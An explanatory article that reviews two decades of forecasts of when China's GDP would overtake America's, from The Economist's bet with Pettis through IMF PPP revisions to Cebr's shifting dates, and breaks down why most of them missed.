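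Cox was more tentative about the overtaking date. He admitted that 2018 seemed soon, but said of the individual assumptions that "they don't seem too whacky". That was fair for each assumption alone, but the date required all of them to hold together for years. In particular, as Cox explained, the yuan had to strengthen while Chinese prices rose faster than American ones.

Halfway through, the bet on size still looked undecided. CFA Institute's *Will China's GDP Surpass That of the US in This Decade?* (6 August 2015) compared the magazine's assumptions with World Bank data for 2012–14 and found them almost exactly right, except that inflation in China was lower than assumed. The yuan had risen by only about 1.5% since the end of 2011, and China's growth advantage in dollar terms was in the high single digits, a little short of the forecast. Five days after the post, China's central bank let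 the yuan fall by almost 2% in a day, and by 2017 it was 9% below its 2013 average.

Pettis won the bet on size easily. Early in 2019, Bloomberg Opinion's *China Could Outrun the U.S. Next Year. Or Never* quoted 2018 GDP figures of $13.09 trillion for China and $20.54 trillion for America. China has since revised its GDP upwards, but its 2018 GDP is still only 68% of America's.

He lost the bet on growth by almost as wide a margin. From 2012 to 2019 China's official real growth averaged 7.1% a year, twice the 3.5% he needed. Including 2020, the first year of the pandemic, lowers the average only to 6.5%. Investment did not stagnate as he had expected, so weak consumption did not hold growth down to 3% within the decade.

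Whether the official figures should settle the bet is a separate question. Pettis later said in the South China Morning Post's *China's GDP growth could be half of reported number* that China's output, properly calculated, would probably be half the recorded number. Half of 7.1% is just over 3.5%, so he would still narrowly lose. Bloomberg Opinion cited a Brookings Institution study that found Chinese growth overstated by about two percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016, and subtracting that from every year still leaves about 5%. The terms of the bet gave him little room in any case, since they left open only which GDP deflator to use.

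Once the decade was over, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, put average growth at 7.2% and called on Pettis to honor the bet on growth. It did not mention that he had won the bet on size. Under the 2012 terms, each side owes the other a bottle, and neither appears to have announced a settlement.

Pettis was right to doubt the date, but his reason was that growth would collapse, and it didn't. The calculator shows that if real growth had been 3% a year from 2010 and The Economist had been right about inflation and the yuan, the ratio of China's GDP to America's in dollars would have risen by about 6% a year. With real growth of 7.3% and the actual inflation and exchange rate, it rose by 5.7%. Lower inflation and a weaker yuan than The Economist had assumed slowed the ratio's rise about as much as the collapse Pettis expected would have.

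### Standard Chartered: 2020, then 2022

Standard Chartered, a London bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, predicted in its *Super-Cycle Report* of November 2010 that China's GDP would overtake America's in 2020. The bank used "super-cycle" to mean a generation or more of unusually fast world growth, driven by trade, investment and urbanisation. According to the Shanghai news site SHINE, it expected China's growth to slow to 8% a year by the middle of the decade. It also expected China's economy to be nearly twice the size of America's by 2030.

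For China's GDP to go from 41% to 100% of America's in ten years, the ratio has to rise by 9.3% a year. Chinese growth of 8% and American growth of 1.8%, its average in the previous decade, would raise it by about 6% a year. The remaining 3% or so a year had to come from real appreciation of the yuan.

Three years later Calverley, Jha and colleagues (2013), in *The super-cycle lives*, moved the date to 2022. They attributed the change mostly to "scaled-back expectations of real-exchange-rate appreciation", so the bank's economists had identified the weak point in their forecast well before the yuan began its long decline. But they did not scale the assumption back very far. They put China's GDP at 55% of America's in 2013 and 93% in 2020. Real growth at the rates they assumed, 7.0% for China and 2.8% for America, would have raised the ratio only to about 73%. The other 20 points depended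 on China's price level rising by more than a quarter relative to America's in seven years.

The report described its adjustment for real exchange rates as "slight", but that adjustment applied to GDP in constant 2012 dollars. The overtaking date came from nominal figures, which also include inflation, and the bank treated inflation of 3–5% as normal for an emerging market. The nominal figures therefore contained far more real appreciation than a reader would expect from the text.

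Calverley and colleagues gave six reasons why emerging markets might slow, starting with the middle-income trap, the tendency of some countries to stall before they become rich. They cited a study by the economist Barry Eichengreen and colleagues of more than 30 countries that had slowed sharply. The slowdowns clustered at incomes of about $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000 a head at PPP, in 2005 dollars. China had reached the lower range and was due to reach the upper one within the decade. The bank replied that its forecast already included a slowdown by Eichengreen's definition, a loss of two points of growth, because it had China's growth falling from 10% to 7%. It added that China was less at risk than the countries that had stalled, because its population was better educated, it exported more high-tech goods and its real exchange rate was rising. The bank had also assumed a rising real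 exchange rate when it estimated the overtaking date.

The growth forecast held up. China's growth from 2013 to 2020 averaged 6.4%, and the shortfall of 0.6 points was largely the pandemic year. That lowers GDP in 2020 by about 4%. In dollars the miss was far larger:

| 2020 | Forecast of November 2013 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China's GDP | $21.9 trillion | $15.0 trillion |
| US GDP | $23.5 trillion | $21.4 trillion |
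| GDP ratio | 93% | 70% |

China's GDP came in 31% below the forecast, and America's 9% below. Between 2013 and 2020 the yuan lost 11% against the dollar. The report's forecast for 2030 looks no better. It was $53.8 trillion for China and $38.5 trillion for America. The IMF now projects $28.6 trillion for China and $40.0 trillion for America in 2031, so the American forecast is close, but the Chinese one is almost twice the IMF's figure.

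The bank named 2020 again in a later report, covered in The Week's *UK to 'drop out of top 10 world economies by 2030'*, but that report combined nominal GDP with PPP exchange rates. China's GDP had by then already passed America's at PPP, so the repeated date is not comparable with the 2010 forecast and does not support it.

### IHS: 2024

On 8 September 2014, IHS forecast that China's nominal GDP would reach $28.25 trillion in 2024 and America's $27.31 trillion, a ratio of 103%, according to DW's *Largest economy in 2024* (2014). Rajiv Biswas, the firm's chief Asia economist, expected China's economy to rebalance towards consumption, with consumer spending growing by 7.7% a year in real terms. Pettis had thought China could rebalance this way only if it grew very slowly, but IHS expected consumption to speed China's rise to first place.

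City AM's *China spends its way to becoming world's largest economy* gives starting GDPs of about $10 trillion for China and $17.4 trillion for the United States. To reach the forecast levels, China's GDP in dollars had to grow by 10.9% a year for ten years and America's by 4.6%. Rebalancing means that consumption grows faster than the rest of the economy, so total real growth had to be below consumption's 7.7%. At least 3 percentage points a year, and probably more, had to come from Chinese inflation and a stronger yuan.

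Over the ten years to 2024, inflation and exchange-rate changes together added almost nothing to the growth of China's GDP in dollars. Real growth averaged 5.8% a year. Prices rose by about 1.6% a year and the yuan fell by about 1.5%, so dollar GDP grew by 5.9% a year. It reached $18.9 trillion in 2024, a third less than IHS had forecast.

American GDP, by contrast, was about $29.3 trillion in 2024, 7% more than IHS expected, mainly because of high inflation after the pandemic. Even if IHS had been exactly right about China, China's GDP would still have been slightly smaller than America's that year.

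## The IMF, the OECD and the overtaking that did happen

Banks and magazines that forecast an overtaking at market exchange rates have so far been wrong. China did overtake the United States at purchasing power parity (PPP). Newspapers usually credit the IMF with forecasting this, though it publishes no overtaking date. Twice a year the IMF projects each member country's GDP about five years ahead, both at market rates and at PPP. Its country economists prepare the figures using common assumptions about world growth and exchange rates, according to the notes to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Database April 2002* (2002). Other people get the date by searching the tables for the first year in which China's GDP is larger.

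### Dates read off a table

In April 2011 Brett Arends, a columnist for the financial news site MarketWatch, wrote in *China's economy will surpass the U.S. in 2016* that the IMF had set a date for the end of the "Age of America" and that nobody had noticed (Arends, 2011). The IMF's PPP table had China's GDP rising from $11.2 trillion in 2011 to $19 trillion in 2016, and America's from $15.2 trillion to $18.8 trillion. CEPR (2011) gave the 2016 figures more exactly as $18.98 trillion and $18.81 trillion, a Chinese lead of less than 1%.

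The column set off what Knowledge at Wharton called a media storm, and the IMF replied to MarketWatch, confirming the numbers but objecting to how the column interpreted them. It argued that PPP "is not the most appropriate measure" for comparing the two economies, because PPP depends on the prices of services that countries do not trade. The IMF preferred market exchange rates, at which the American economy was 130% larger than China's and would still be 70% larger in 2016.

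Other economists at the time gave different dates for China's GDP overtaking America's at PPP. Yao (2011), in *When Will China's Economy Overtake America's?*, listed three. The IMF's tables gave 2016, a study co-authored by Robert Feenstra of the University of California, Davis, gave 2014, and Arvind Subramanian of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued that China had already passed America in 2010. They disagreed less about China's growth than about its prices. The IMF put China's 2010 GDP at $10.1 trillion and America's at $14.7 trillion, so Subramanian had to value the same Chinese output at almost 50% more than the IMF did.

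The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published projections to 2060 in November 2012. They also had China passing the United States by 2016, at 2005 PPPs, according to GlobalCapital's *China to overtake US as top economy by 2016*. The OECD expected China to grow faster than any other country it covered until 2020, when India and Indonesia would overtake it, partly because China's working-age population would shrink faster. (Its later projections have China's share of world output peaking.)

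By early 2014 the date in the IMF's tables had slipped to 2019. In 2011 the IMF had projected that the PPP ratio would rise from 74% by about 6.5% a year. *Do We Understand the Math Behind the PPP Calculations?* (Pettis, 2014) quotes the Financial Times, which cited IMF figures of 24% growth for China between 2011 and 2014 and 7.6% for America. At those rates the ratio rises by only 4.8% a year and goes from 74% in 2011 to 100% in 2018. Slower relative growth therefore explains about two of the three years of delay.

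### How statisticians make a PPP rate

The International Comparison Program (ICP), which the World Bank coordinates, supplies the prices behind most PPP figures. The 2011 round covered 199 economies, according to the World Bank's *2011 International Comparison Program Summary Results Release Compares the Real Size* (2014). Statisticians draw up a list of comparable consumer goods, government services and capital goods, then collect their prices at about the same time, in many places if the country is large. They average the price ratios using weights that reflect spending. For 2011 this gave a PPP rate of 3.5 yuan to the dollar, when the market rate was 6.46.

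A survey this large is too expensive to repeat every year, and the 2011 round was the first since 2005. For the years in between, statisticians extrapolate. They take the last PPP rate and adjust it for the difference in inflation. If a haircut economy had a PPP rate of 1.75 yuan to the dollar in 2005, and prices then rose by 30% in China and 15% in the United States, the new rate would be

1.75 × 1.30 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.98

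Between surveys, the PPP ratio of China's GDP to America's grows only by the difference in real growth. Chinese inflation raises GDP in yuan and the PPP rate by the same proportion, so it cancels out, and the market exchange rate is not used.

The weakness is that each country's price index follows that country's own mix of goods. Small differences in what the two indices cover, or in how statisticians adjust for quality, cause errors that build up until the next survey corrects them all at once.

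### The revision of April 2014

The ICP published its 2011 results on 29 and 30 April 2014. They put China's GDP at 87% of America's in 2011, compared with 43% in the 2005 round. The 87% figure made headlines, and PRI (2014) noted that it was on page 81 of a 92-page report. Eurostat's *EU, US and China together account for half of world GDP* (2014) expressed the same result as shares of world output, 14.9% for China and 17.1% for the United States.

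The ratio of China's GDP to America's doubled from 43% to 87%, partly because of growth and partly because of a change in measurement. Extrapolating from the 2005 prices, the IMF had already put the ratio at 74% in 2011. Growth had multiplied the ratio by about 1.7 in six years, and the new prices multiplied it by a further 1.18. ChinaFile's *Will China's Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014) put the change in the estimate at 20%. The estimate changed because statisticians had concluded that Chinese prices were lower than they had thought, so the same spending in yuan must have bought more.

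The overtaking date followed from simple arithmetic. Applying the IMF's growth figures for 2011 to 2014 to the new starting point gives

87% × 1.24 ÷ 1.076 ≈ 100%

The IMF's *WEO Update* (2014) adopted the new PPP rates in July, and the October tables put China ahead of America, with a GDP of $17.6 trillion against $17.4 trillion. The Congressional Research Service's *China as the World's "Largest Economy"* (2015) put the lead at 1.1%. The two figures were close enough that a New York Times article reversed them, as CEPR's *China and the United States* (2014) pointed out.

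The new prices moved the date from 2019 to 2014. When the ratio grows by 4 to 5% a year, a one-off rise of a fifth brings the date forward by four to five years, so the price revision explains nearly all of the change. Later price surveys and revisions to GDP moved the date again.

| Source of the date | Published | PPP overtaking date |
|---|---|---|
| Subramanian | 2011 | 2010 |
| Feenstra and co-authors | 2011 | 2014 |
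| IMF tables | April 2011 | 2016 |
| OECD | November 2012 | 2016 |
| IMF tables | early 2014 | 2019 |
| IMF tables with new prices | October 2014 | 2014 |
| IMF tables | October 2026 | 2016 |

The last row dates an event ten years in the past, and another price survey could still change that date. The 2011 reading of the IMF's tables agrees with today's data, but partly by luck. Working back from 103% in 2016, with the ratio growing about 5% a year, puts China's GDP at roughly 81% of America's in 2011. The IMF started too low, at 74%, and overestimated how fast the ratio would grow, so the two errors offset each other.

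### Whether PPP measures national power

The news produced little celebration in China. The Harvard economist Richard Cooper reported that one senior Chinese official said the country was not ready for the responsibilities of the world's largest economy. Cooper (2014), in *Will China's Economy Surpass the United States in 2014?*, thought the Chinese were right to play down the news. He accepted PPP for comparing living standards but called it "extremely misleading" for comparing total GDP.

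One of his reasons is that the answer depends on whose prices the statisticians use. Suppose China produces 1,000 haircuts and 20 phones, and the United States produces 500 haircuts and 60 phones. A haircut costs $20 in America and 35 yuan in China, and a phone costs $500 and 3,500 yuan. At American prices China's output is worth $30,000 and America's $40,000, a ratio of 75%. At Chinese prices the figures are 105,000 and 227,500 yuan, a ratio of 46%. The ratio is higher at American prices because China produces more haircuts, and haircuts are more expensive relative to phones in America. Both sets of prices are valid, so statisticians typically take the geometric average of the two ratios, which here is 59%.

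Cooper put the gap between the two methods at a factor of 1.7 for the actual economies. If the ICP's 87% lies in the middle of that range, the extremes are about 67% and 113%. Depending on the method, China had either passed America before 2011 or would not do so until around 2020. The choice of method therefore matters far more than whether a forecaster expects China to grow by 7% or 8%.

Cooper also pointed out that the output of teachers, officials and soldiers is hard to measure, so statisticians count their wages instead. Converting at PPP in effect credits a Chinese soldier with an American soldier's pay, though not with the American's equipment. If Chinese workers are less productive than Americans in export industries, they are probably less productive in services too, in which case their low wages partly reflect low output. Cooper concluded that market exchange rates, perhaps averaged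 over several years, are the best measure of an open economy's relative size, because countries trade and invest at those rates.

The St. Louis Fed's *Why News of China's Economy Surpassing the U.S.'s* noted that people in poor countries mostly buy lower-quality goods. A comparison that treats those goods as equal to American ones overstates poor countries' output.

Pettis, who had bet against The Economist's 2018 date, agreed that market exchange rates are the right way to measure geopolitical weight, but he also objected to the GDP figures themselves. If a company borrows $100 to build something worth $80, the missing $20 should eventually appear as a loss. In America it usually does, through default or a write-down, but Chinese banks tend to roll the loan over. The loss stays on the books as an asset, so GDP is higher than it would be under American practice. Pettis roughly estimated that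 this overstated China's GDP relative to America's by 20–30%, which is about as large as the PPP revision. Bad investments inflate nominal GDP by just as much, so this objection isn't an argument for market rates.

Supporters of PPP argue that it measures real output better than market exchange rates do. Arends replied to the IMF that the dollar had fallen nearly 10% against the euro in early 2011, yet nobody thought the American economy had shrunk by a tenth relative to Europe's. China was also holding down the yuan by buying dollars, which made its economy look smaller at market rates than it was. Pettis claimed that hardly any economist took PPP measures very seriously, but the Congressional Research Service reported that many considered them more accurate for some GDP comparisons. The IMF itself uses PPP weights to calculate world growth.

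Arends and the IMF were largely answering different questions, because the better measure depends on what the money has to buy. China pays its soldiers, engineers and builders in yuan at Chinese prices, so market exchange rates understate how many it can afford, but they are the right rates for its imports.

Measuring GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) removes inflation and the exchange rate from the forecast, and these have caused most of the errors in forecasts at market rates. But the estimate of China's GDP can jump by a fifth when a new price survey is published, as it did in 2014.

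### Subramanian's index of dominance

In his 2011 book *Eclipse*, Subramanian forecast economic power directly. His index combined a country's share of world trade, its net capital exports and its share of world GDP, measured at both market rates and PPP. He based the weights loosely on the formula the IMF uses to allocate votes. The index reproduced Britain's dominance in 1870, its rivalry with Germany in 1913 and America's rise afterwards. He predicted that China would rank first by 2020.

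In September 2021 The Economist applied Subramanian's original formula to the latest data in *Is China already the world's most dominant economy?* and found that China had become the most dominant economy in 2020. China's growth had slowed no more than Subramanian expected, and the pandemic had raised its share of world trade.

This is one of the few forecasts from the period that came true on schedule, even though China's nominal GDP was 70% of America's at the time. That was possible because the index gives a lot of weight to trade, capital exports and PPP, all areas where China was strong. The Economist noted that other authors' indices include wealth or GDP per head, which favour America. The index also counts every dollar of exports equally, although some high-tech exports give America a "chokehold" over China that is worth more than their price.

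Subramanian was less accurate about what dominance would bring. He thought China's weight could soon make the yuan a rival to the dollar. In October 2014 the yuan made up 1.6% of global payments and the dollar 43.5%, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in 2021 The Economist still saw little progress. China had tightened its capital controls to support the yuan. Subramanian had allowed for controls, but expected China to use them to keep the yuan cheap.

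### The IMF's record at market exchange rates

The IMF's nominal projections are easier to check, because the comparison doesn't depend on a price survey. The table compares projections from three editions with the latest figures, in trillions of dollars. For 2027, the latest figure is the IMF's October 2026 projection.

| Edition | Year projected | China | United States | GDP ratio | Latest ratio |
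|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 2016 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 60% | 61% |
| October 2022 | 2027 | 26.5 | 30.3 | 88% | 67% |
| April 2026 | 2031 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 70% | 71% |

The 2011 figures, which come from a CNN report that China Digital Times reproduced, were almost exactly right, again partly by luck. The IMF expected the nominal ratio and the PPP ratio to rise at nearly the same pace, 6.2% and 6.5% a year, because it assumes that real exchange rates stay constant. China's real growth relative to America's was slower than that, but the yuan and Chinese prices rose enough in the first few years to make up the difference.

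The October 2022 edition did much worse, though published versions of its figure for China conflict. A forum user, j17wang, in *Chinese Economics Thread*, gave 2027 GDP as $28.25 trillion for China and $30.28 trillion for America, a ratio of 93%. CEIC's *China Forecast*, a statistical database, lists the IMF's projection for China as $18,826 per person, or about $26.5 trillion for 1.41 billion people. The table uses this lower figure, and the forecast still misses by 21 percentage points.

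China's GDP in 2027 now looks likely to be 13% below the 2022 projection and America's 14% above it, so the two errors contributed about equally to the miss. In the CEIC series, China's income per person was projected to rise by 7.7% a year in dollars between 2022 and 2027. On current figures, China's dollar GDP rises by 4.6% a year over the same period, slightly less than its real growth. Chinese inflation and the yuan were expected to add about three percentage points a year to dollar growth, but they have added nothing.

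The IMF expected those three points because it assumed a constant real exchange rate, which makes Chinese prices in dollars rise about as fast as prices abroad. Instead, Chinese prices stayed flat in dollars while American prices rose quickly. American real growth also beat expectations, which explains part of the higher American figure.

The IMF's forecast was more accurate when the comparison excluded prices and the exchange rate. In October 2014 it projected that China's PPP GDP would rise from 101% of America's that year to 122% in 2019, an increase in the ratio of 3.8% a year. Current data put the crossing two years later, in 2016, but the ratio then rose at the projected pace, from 103% that year to 124% in 2021.

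In the October 2026 edition, China's dollar GDP grows by 5.8% a year and America's by 4.1%, which takes China's GDP to 71% of America's by 2031. The gap in dollars still widens, from $11.1 trillion in 2026 to $11.4 trillion in 2031. For China to catch up by then, its price level would have to rise by 40% relative to America's, on top of the projected growth.

These figures also change between editions. In April 2026 the IMF projected a 2031 GDP of $27.5 trillion for China and $39.0 trillion for America, according to NewsX. Six months later it had added more than $1 trillion to China's figure and a little over $0.9 trillion to America's. The two increases mostly offset each other, so the ratio of China's GDP to America's rose by only one percentage point.

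### Japan, India and Britain

The IMF's tables currently imply two other overtakings, and both dates have already moved. According to Cailian Press' *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越 降至全球第六* (2026), the IMF had expected India's nominal GDP to pass Japan's in 2025, but it did not. Some articles had already reported it as fact, including Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026*, a repost from December 2025, which stated that India "overtook Japan for fourth place in 2025" and put its 2026 GDP at $4.5 trillion.

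The IMF's October 2026 data put India's GDP at $3.91 trillion in 2025, 12% below Japan's $4.45 trillion, and at $4.06 trillion in 2026. India's economy was growing quickly in real terms, but its GDP in dollars rose by only about 4% in each year. As with China, real growth raised GDP in dollars by less than forecasters expected.

The IMF now expects India and Britain both to pass Japan in 2027, with GDPs of $4.52 trillion for India, $4.49 trillion for Britain and $4.47 trillion for Japan. India's projected lead over Japan is 1.2%, so Japan would stay fourth if the yen were slightly more than 1.2% stronger than the IMF assumes.

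In April 2026 the IMF's forecasts had Britain overtaking Japan in 2029. Six months later the date was two years earlier, although neither economy had changed dramatically. Between the two editions, the forecast for Britain's GDP in 2031 rose by 0.7% and the forecast for Japan's fell by 2.5%, a relative shift of about 3%. The IMF expects Britain to gain on Japan by 2% a year after 2027, so a shift of that size moves the date by about a year and a half.

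In the IMF's figures, China gains on the United States even more slowly, so a lasting 3% move in the yuan would shift any overtaking date extrapolated from them by almost two years.

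## Yearly forecasts before and after the pandemic

The Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr), a consultancy in London, has published a ranking of the world's economies every December since 2009. Unlike the IMF, Cebr names the year in which it expects China's GDP to overtake America's, and since 2013 it has changed that year in every edition except one. In December 2020, after China had come through the first year of the pandemic better than the West, Cebr brought the date forward to 2028. It has since pushed the date back by 17 years. Banks and think tanks revised their dates in the same directions at about the same time.

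### Cebr's dates from 2013 to 2025

Cebr estimates each country's current-year GDP in dollars and then forecasts real growth, inflation and the exchange rate over the next 15 years, according to its *Macroeconomic forecasting*. Cebr names each edition after the coming year, so the 2026 edition came out in December 2025. The table uses publication dates.

| Published | Overtaking date | Forecast horizon | Revision | Main reason given |
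|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2028 | 15 years | | |
| December 2014 | 2025 | 11 years | 3 years earlier | China revised its GDP upwards |
| December 2015 | 2029 | 14 years | 4 years later | Slower growth in China, weaker yuan |
| December 2016 | 2029 | 13 years | none | |
| December 2017 | 2030 | 13 years | 1 year later | Trump's trade policy milder than expected |
| December 2018 | 2032 | 14 years | 2 years later | Trade war, weaker yuan |
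| December 2019 | 2033 | 14 years | 1 year later | Strong US economy, slower growth in China |
| December 2020 | 2028 | 8 years | 5 years earlier | Pandemic |
| December 2021 | 2030 | 9 years | 2 years later | |
| December 2022 | 2036 | 14 years | 6 years later | Zero-Covid policy, trade tensions, strong US growth and dollar |
| December 2023 | 2037 | 14 years | 1 year later | |
| December 2024 | after 2039 | over 15 years | at least 3 years later | Property slump and weak demand in China |
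| December 2025 | 2045 | 20 years | earlier | Weaker long-term outlook for the US |

Cebr's early forecasts were more cautious than its rivals'. Its December 2011 ranking ran to 2020 and still had America first in that year, according to a BBC report reposted as *Brazilian economy overtakes UK, now 6th largest*. In the same month, The Economist brought its date for China overtaking America forward to 2018. Two years later, Cebr settled on 2028, which it called "much later than most previous predictions", as quoted in McIntyre's *China Will Pass U.S. as No. 1 Economy in 2028*. Even 2028 now looks far too early, since the ratio of China's GDP to America's would have to rise by about 23% in each of the next two years.

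In most editions, the overtaking was forecast to be 13 to 15 years away. It was 15 years away in the December 2013 forecast and still 14 years away in the December 2023 one.

Cebr's first revision moved the date from 2028 to 2025. It attributed the change to China's fuller measurement of its service sector in 2014, which added an amount as large as the whole Malaysian economy to China's GDP, "and some other revisions". The other revisions must account for most of the change. Malaysia's GDP was about 3% of China's, and the 2025 date required the ratio of China's GDP to America's to rise by about 4.6% a year, so a one-off gain of 3% would bring the date forward by only about eight months. Cebr also warned that currencies "always behave with a mind of their own". China's GDP did not overtake America's by 2025.

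A year later Cebr moved the date back to 2029 because China had slowed more suddenly than expected and its currency had weakened.

Over the next few years Cebr twice moved its date back, and the reasons it gave, both involving American trade policy, don't fit together well. In 2017 it put the date at 2030, a year later than in 2016. The news site Inverse quoted its reason, which was that President Trump had done less damage to trade than Cebr had feared, so America would stay first for longer. This implies that tariffs would have hurt America more than China. But after the tariffs arrived, Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2019* (2018) moved the date back again, to 2032. It argued that the trade war had slowed Chinese manufacturing and that Beijing had responded with stimulus, which had weakened the yuan. An article that Cebr (2019) put on its website a few weeks later instead explained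 the delay by faster American growth.

Both explanations may be partly true, because a tariff's effect on the ratio of the two GDPs depends on which economy it slows more and on how the exchange rate moves. So a forecaster who knew in 2016 that a trade war was coming would still not have known whether to move the overtaking date earlier or later.

Newspapers sometimes added errors. The headline of Bloomberg's *China to Overtake U.S. Economy by 2032 as Asian Might Builds* (2017) used the last year in Cebr's table, although Cebr expected China to overtake the US in 2030.

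Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2020*, published in December 2019, moved the date to 2033. Its main surprise was America, whose share of world GDP had risen from 21.2% in 2011 to 24.8% in 2019, the highest since 2007. Cebr expected the share to peak that year, as the budget deficit and trade disputes began to hurt. The expected decline has not happened so far. In Cebr's *World Economic League Table 2026* (2025), North America's share of world GDP rises from 26.8% in 2020 to 28.1% in 2025, while the share of East Asia and the Pacific falls from 32.2% to 28.4%.

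### The pandemic brings the date forward

In December 2020 Cebr moved its forecast of when China's GDP would overtake America's from 2033 to 2028, its largest revision in China's favour. Cebr credited China's "skilful management of the pandemic", with its strict early lockdown, and expected lasting damage to growth in the West, according to Fox Business' *China will overtake US as world's top economy in 2028*. China had recovered swiftly, and Cebr wanted Western governments to pay more attention to Asian practice (Burden, 2020, *U.S. economy to drop to No. 2 earlier due to pandemic*).

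Other forecasters made similar changes within weeks. Elegant (2021), in *China's 2020 GDP means it will overtake U.S. as world's No. 1*, collected several of them:

- Oxford Economics, a British forecasting firm, went from 2030 to 2029.
- Nomura, a Japanese bank, went from 2030 to 2028, or 2026 if the yuan kept rising.
- Bruce Pang of the investment bank China Renaissance went from about 15 years to "ten years or longer".

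The agreement between Nomura and Cebr is weaker evidence than it looks, because both started from the same ratio of China's GDP to America's. Nomura's economists extrapolated from the IMF's projections, and Cebr takes its base data from the IMF. Both were also reacting to the news that China's economy had grown by 2.3% in 2020 while the other large economies shrank.

From a forecast overtaking date, we can use the formula to work out the yearly gain in the ratio that the forecaster must have assumed. The table shows these gains for Cebr's forecasts, using today's figures for the starting ratio.

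| Edition | GDP ratio that year | Overtaking date | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 68% | 2033 | 2.8% |
| December 2020 | 70% | 2028 | 4.5% |
| December 2021 | 77% | 2030 | 3.0% |
| December 2022 | 70% | 2036 | 2.6% |
| December 2023 | 66% | 2037 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | 64% | 2045 | 2.3% |

In 2020 the ratio of China's GDP to America's rose by only about two points. If it had then grown at the 2.8% a year implied by the previous edition, China would still have overtaken America in 2033. The five-year revision therefore came almost entirely from Cebr's forecast of future growth, which had become much more favourable to China after one unusual year.

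Cebr's 2028 date depended on real appreciation of the yuan as well as on China's faster growth. Cebr expected China to grow by 5.7% a year from 2021 to 2025 and 4.5% a year after that, and America to grow by 1.9% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 1.6% a year after that. Even if the American economy had not grown in 2021, these rates would have raised China's GDP to only about 94% of America's by 2028.

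The growth forecasts were fairly accurate. China grew by an average of 5.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, slightly less than Cebr expected. America grew by about 2.6% a year from 2022 to 2025, against a forecast of 1.8%. If the ratio of China's GDP to America's had risen evenly towards 100% in 2028, it would have been about 88% in 2025. Using actual growth for both countries lowers that to about 84%. The actual ratio was 64%, so errors in the growth forecasts explain roughly 4 of the 24 percentage points by which it fell short.

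Nomura said its earlier date depended on the exchange rate. The yuan kept rising for a while and was about 7% stronger against the dollar in 2021 than in 2020. Nomura saw "a high likelihood" that China would overtake America in 2026, but China has not come close.

### Why the ratio fell after 2021

The ratio of China's GDP to America's has fallen from its 2021 peak of 77%. Official growth rates, exchange rates and the IMF's GDP figures show how much real growth, prices and the currency each contributed to the fall. The change in Chinese prices is calculated as the part of the change in China's dollar GDP that is not due to real growth or the yuan's exchange rate.

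| | 2021 to 2025 | 2021 to 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| China's real growth | +20% | +25% |
| Chinese prices | 0% | −5% together with the yuan |
| Yuan against the dollar | −10% | |
| US real growth | +11% | +13% |
| US prices | +17% | +21% |
| GDP ratio at the end | 64% | 66% |

For the first four years, the identity gives

(1.20 × 1.00 × 0.90) ÷ (1.11 × 1.17) ≈ 0.83

and 77% × 0.83 is 64%. Real growth alone would have raised the ratio to about 83% by 2025. China's economy kept growing faster than America's throughout, even in 2022, when strict lockdowns held its growth to 3.1% and America grew by 2.5%.

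Changing one term at a time shows how much each of the other three lowered the 2025 ratio. If the yuan had held its 2021 value, the ratio would have been about 71%. If either American or Chinese prices had risen by 2% a year, it would have been 69%. These effects are not really independent, because when one country has much higher inflation than another, its currency usually loses value over time, which leaves the ratio roughly where it was. Between 2021 and 2025, however, America had higher inflation and the dollar strengthened, so both lowered the ratio.

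The main reason was interest rates. American inflation had reached 6.8% by the time Cebr published its December 2021 edition (Reuters, *World economy to top $100 trillion in 2022 for first time*, 2021). The Federal Reserve responded by raising interest rates sharply, and higher returns on dollar assets drew in money from abroad. In autumn 2022, Roberts's *Is China stuck in second place?* noted that China was the only major economy cutting rates, as officials tried to revive growth, and that the yuan had fallen by more than 10% against the dollar that year.

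Roberts quoted Bert Hofman, a former head of the World Bank's China office, who expected the gap between the two economies to widen from $5.3 trillion in 2021 to $8.3 trillion in 2022. Hofman attributed this to low real growth, modest inflation and the yuan's exchange rate. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute concluded that China's economy would shrink in dollars that year. On current figures, China's economy grew by about 1% in dollars and the gap reached a little under $8 trillion, close to Hofman's forecast.

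China's interest rates were low partly because of its property slump. Large developers ran out of money, unfinished flats piled up, and builders bought less steel, cement and machinery. The effect on the economy depends on the size of the property sector, and Cebr's *The Chinese economy* (2023) compared two estimates of it. A widely cited paper co-written by the economist Kenneth Rogoff put property at 30% of GDP, against 20% in Britain and France. If that is right, China would have to move a tenth of its GDP into other activities. Research by the Spanish bank CaixaBank put the share at only 24%. Cebr thought the developers were bankrupt in practice and that their lenders would eventually have to accept losses. It did not expect a wave of forced sales, because many owners had bought flats with undeclared money and selling would expose them to tax bills or prosecution.

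The slump hurt prices more than output. Households spent cautiously while the government steered investment towards industry, so factories produced more than people in China wanted to buy, and companies cut prices. Goods sold at lower prices, including exports, still count in full in real GDP, so China's real growth stayed near 5% in 2024 and 2025 while its GDP in yuan grew by only about 4% a year. Cebr expects the push for industrial and technological self-sufficiency to keep holding prices down.

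The fall looks worse when measured from 2021. China's GDP in dollars rose by 21% that year, more than twice its real growth, because of higher prices and a stronger yuan. Measured from 2020, the ratio is down by 4 points instead of 11.

### Cebr's retreat to 2045

Cebr's six-year revision in December 2022 was among the largest it had made to any forecast. Its *World Economic League Table 2023* cited China's zero-Covid policy of repeated lockdowns and its growing trade tensions with the West. Cebr economist Karl Thompson added that American growth and the dollar had been stronger than expected.

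The lower starting ratio of China's GDP to America's accounts for much of the six-year delay. The previous edition implied that the ratio would rise by about 3% a year. Applying that rate to the ratio at the end of 2022 moves the overtaking date to 2033 or 2034, depending on whether one uses the figures available then or today's, which explains three or four of the six years. China's economy grew slightly faster than America's in real terms in 2022, so the ratio fell because of prices and the exchange rate.

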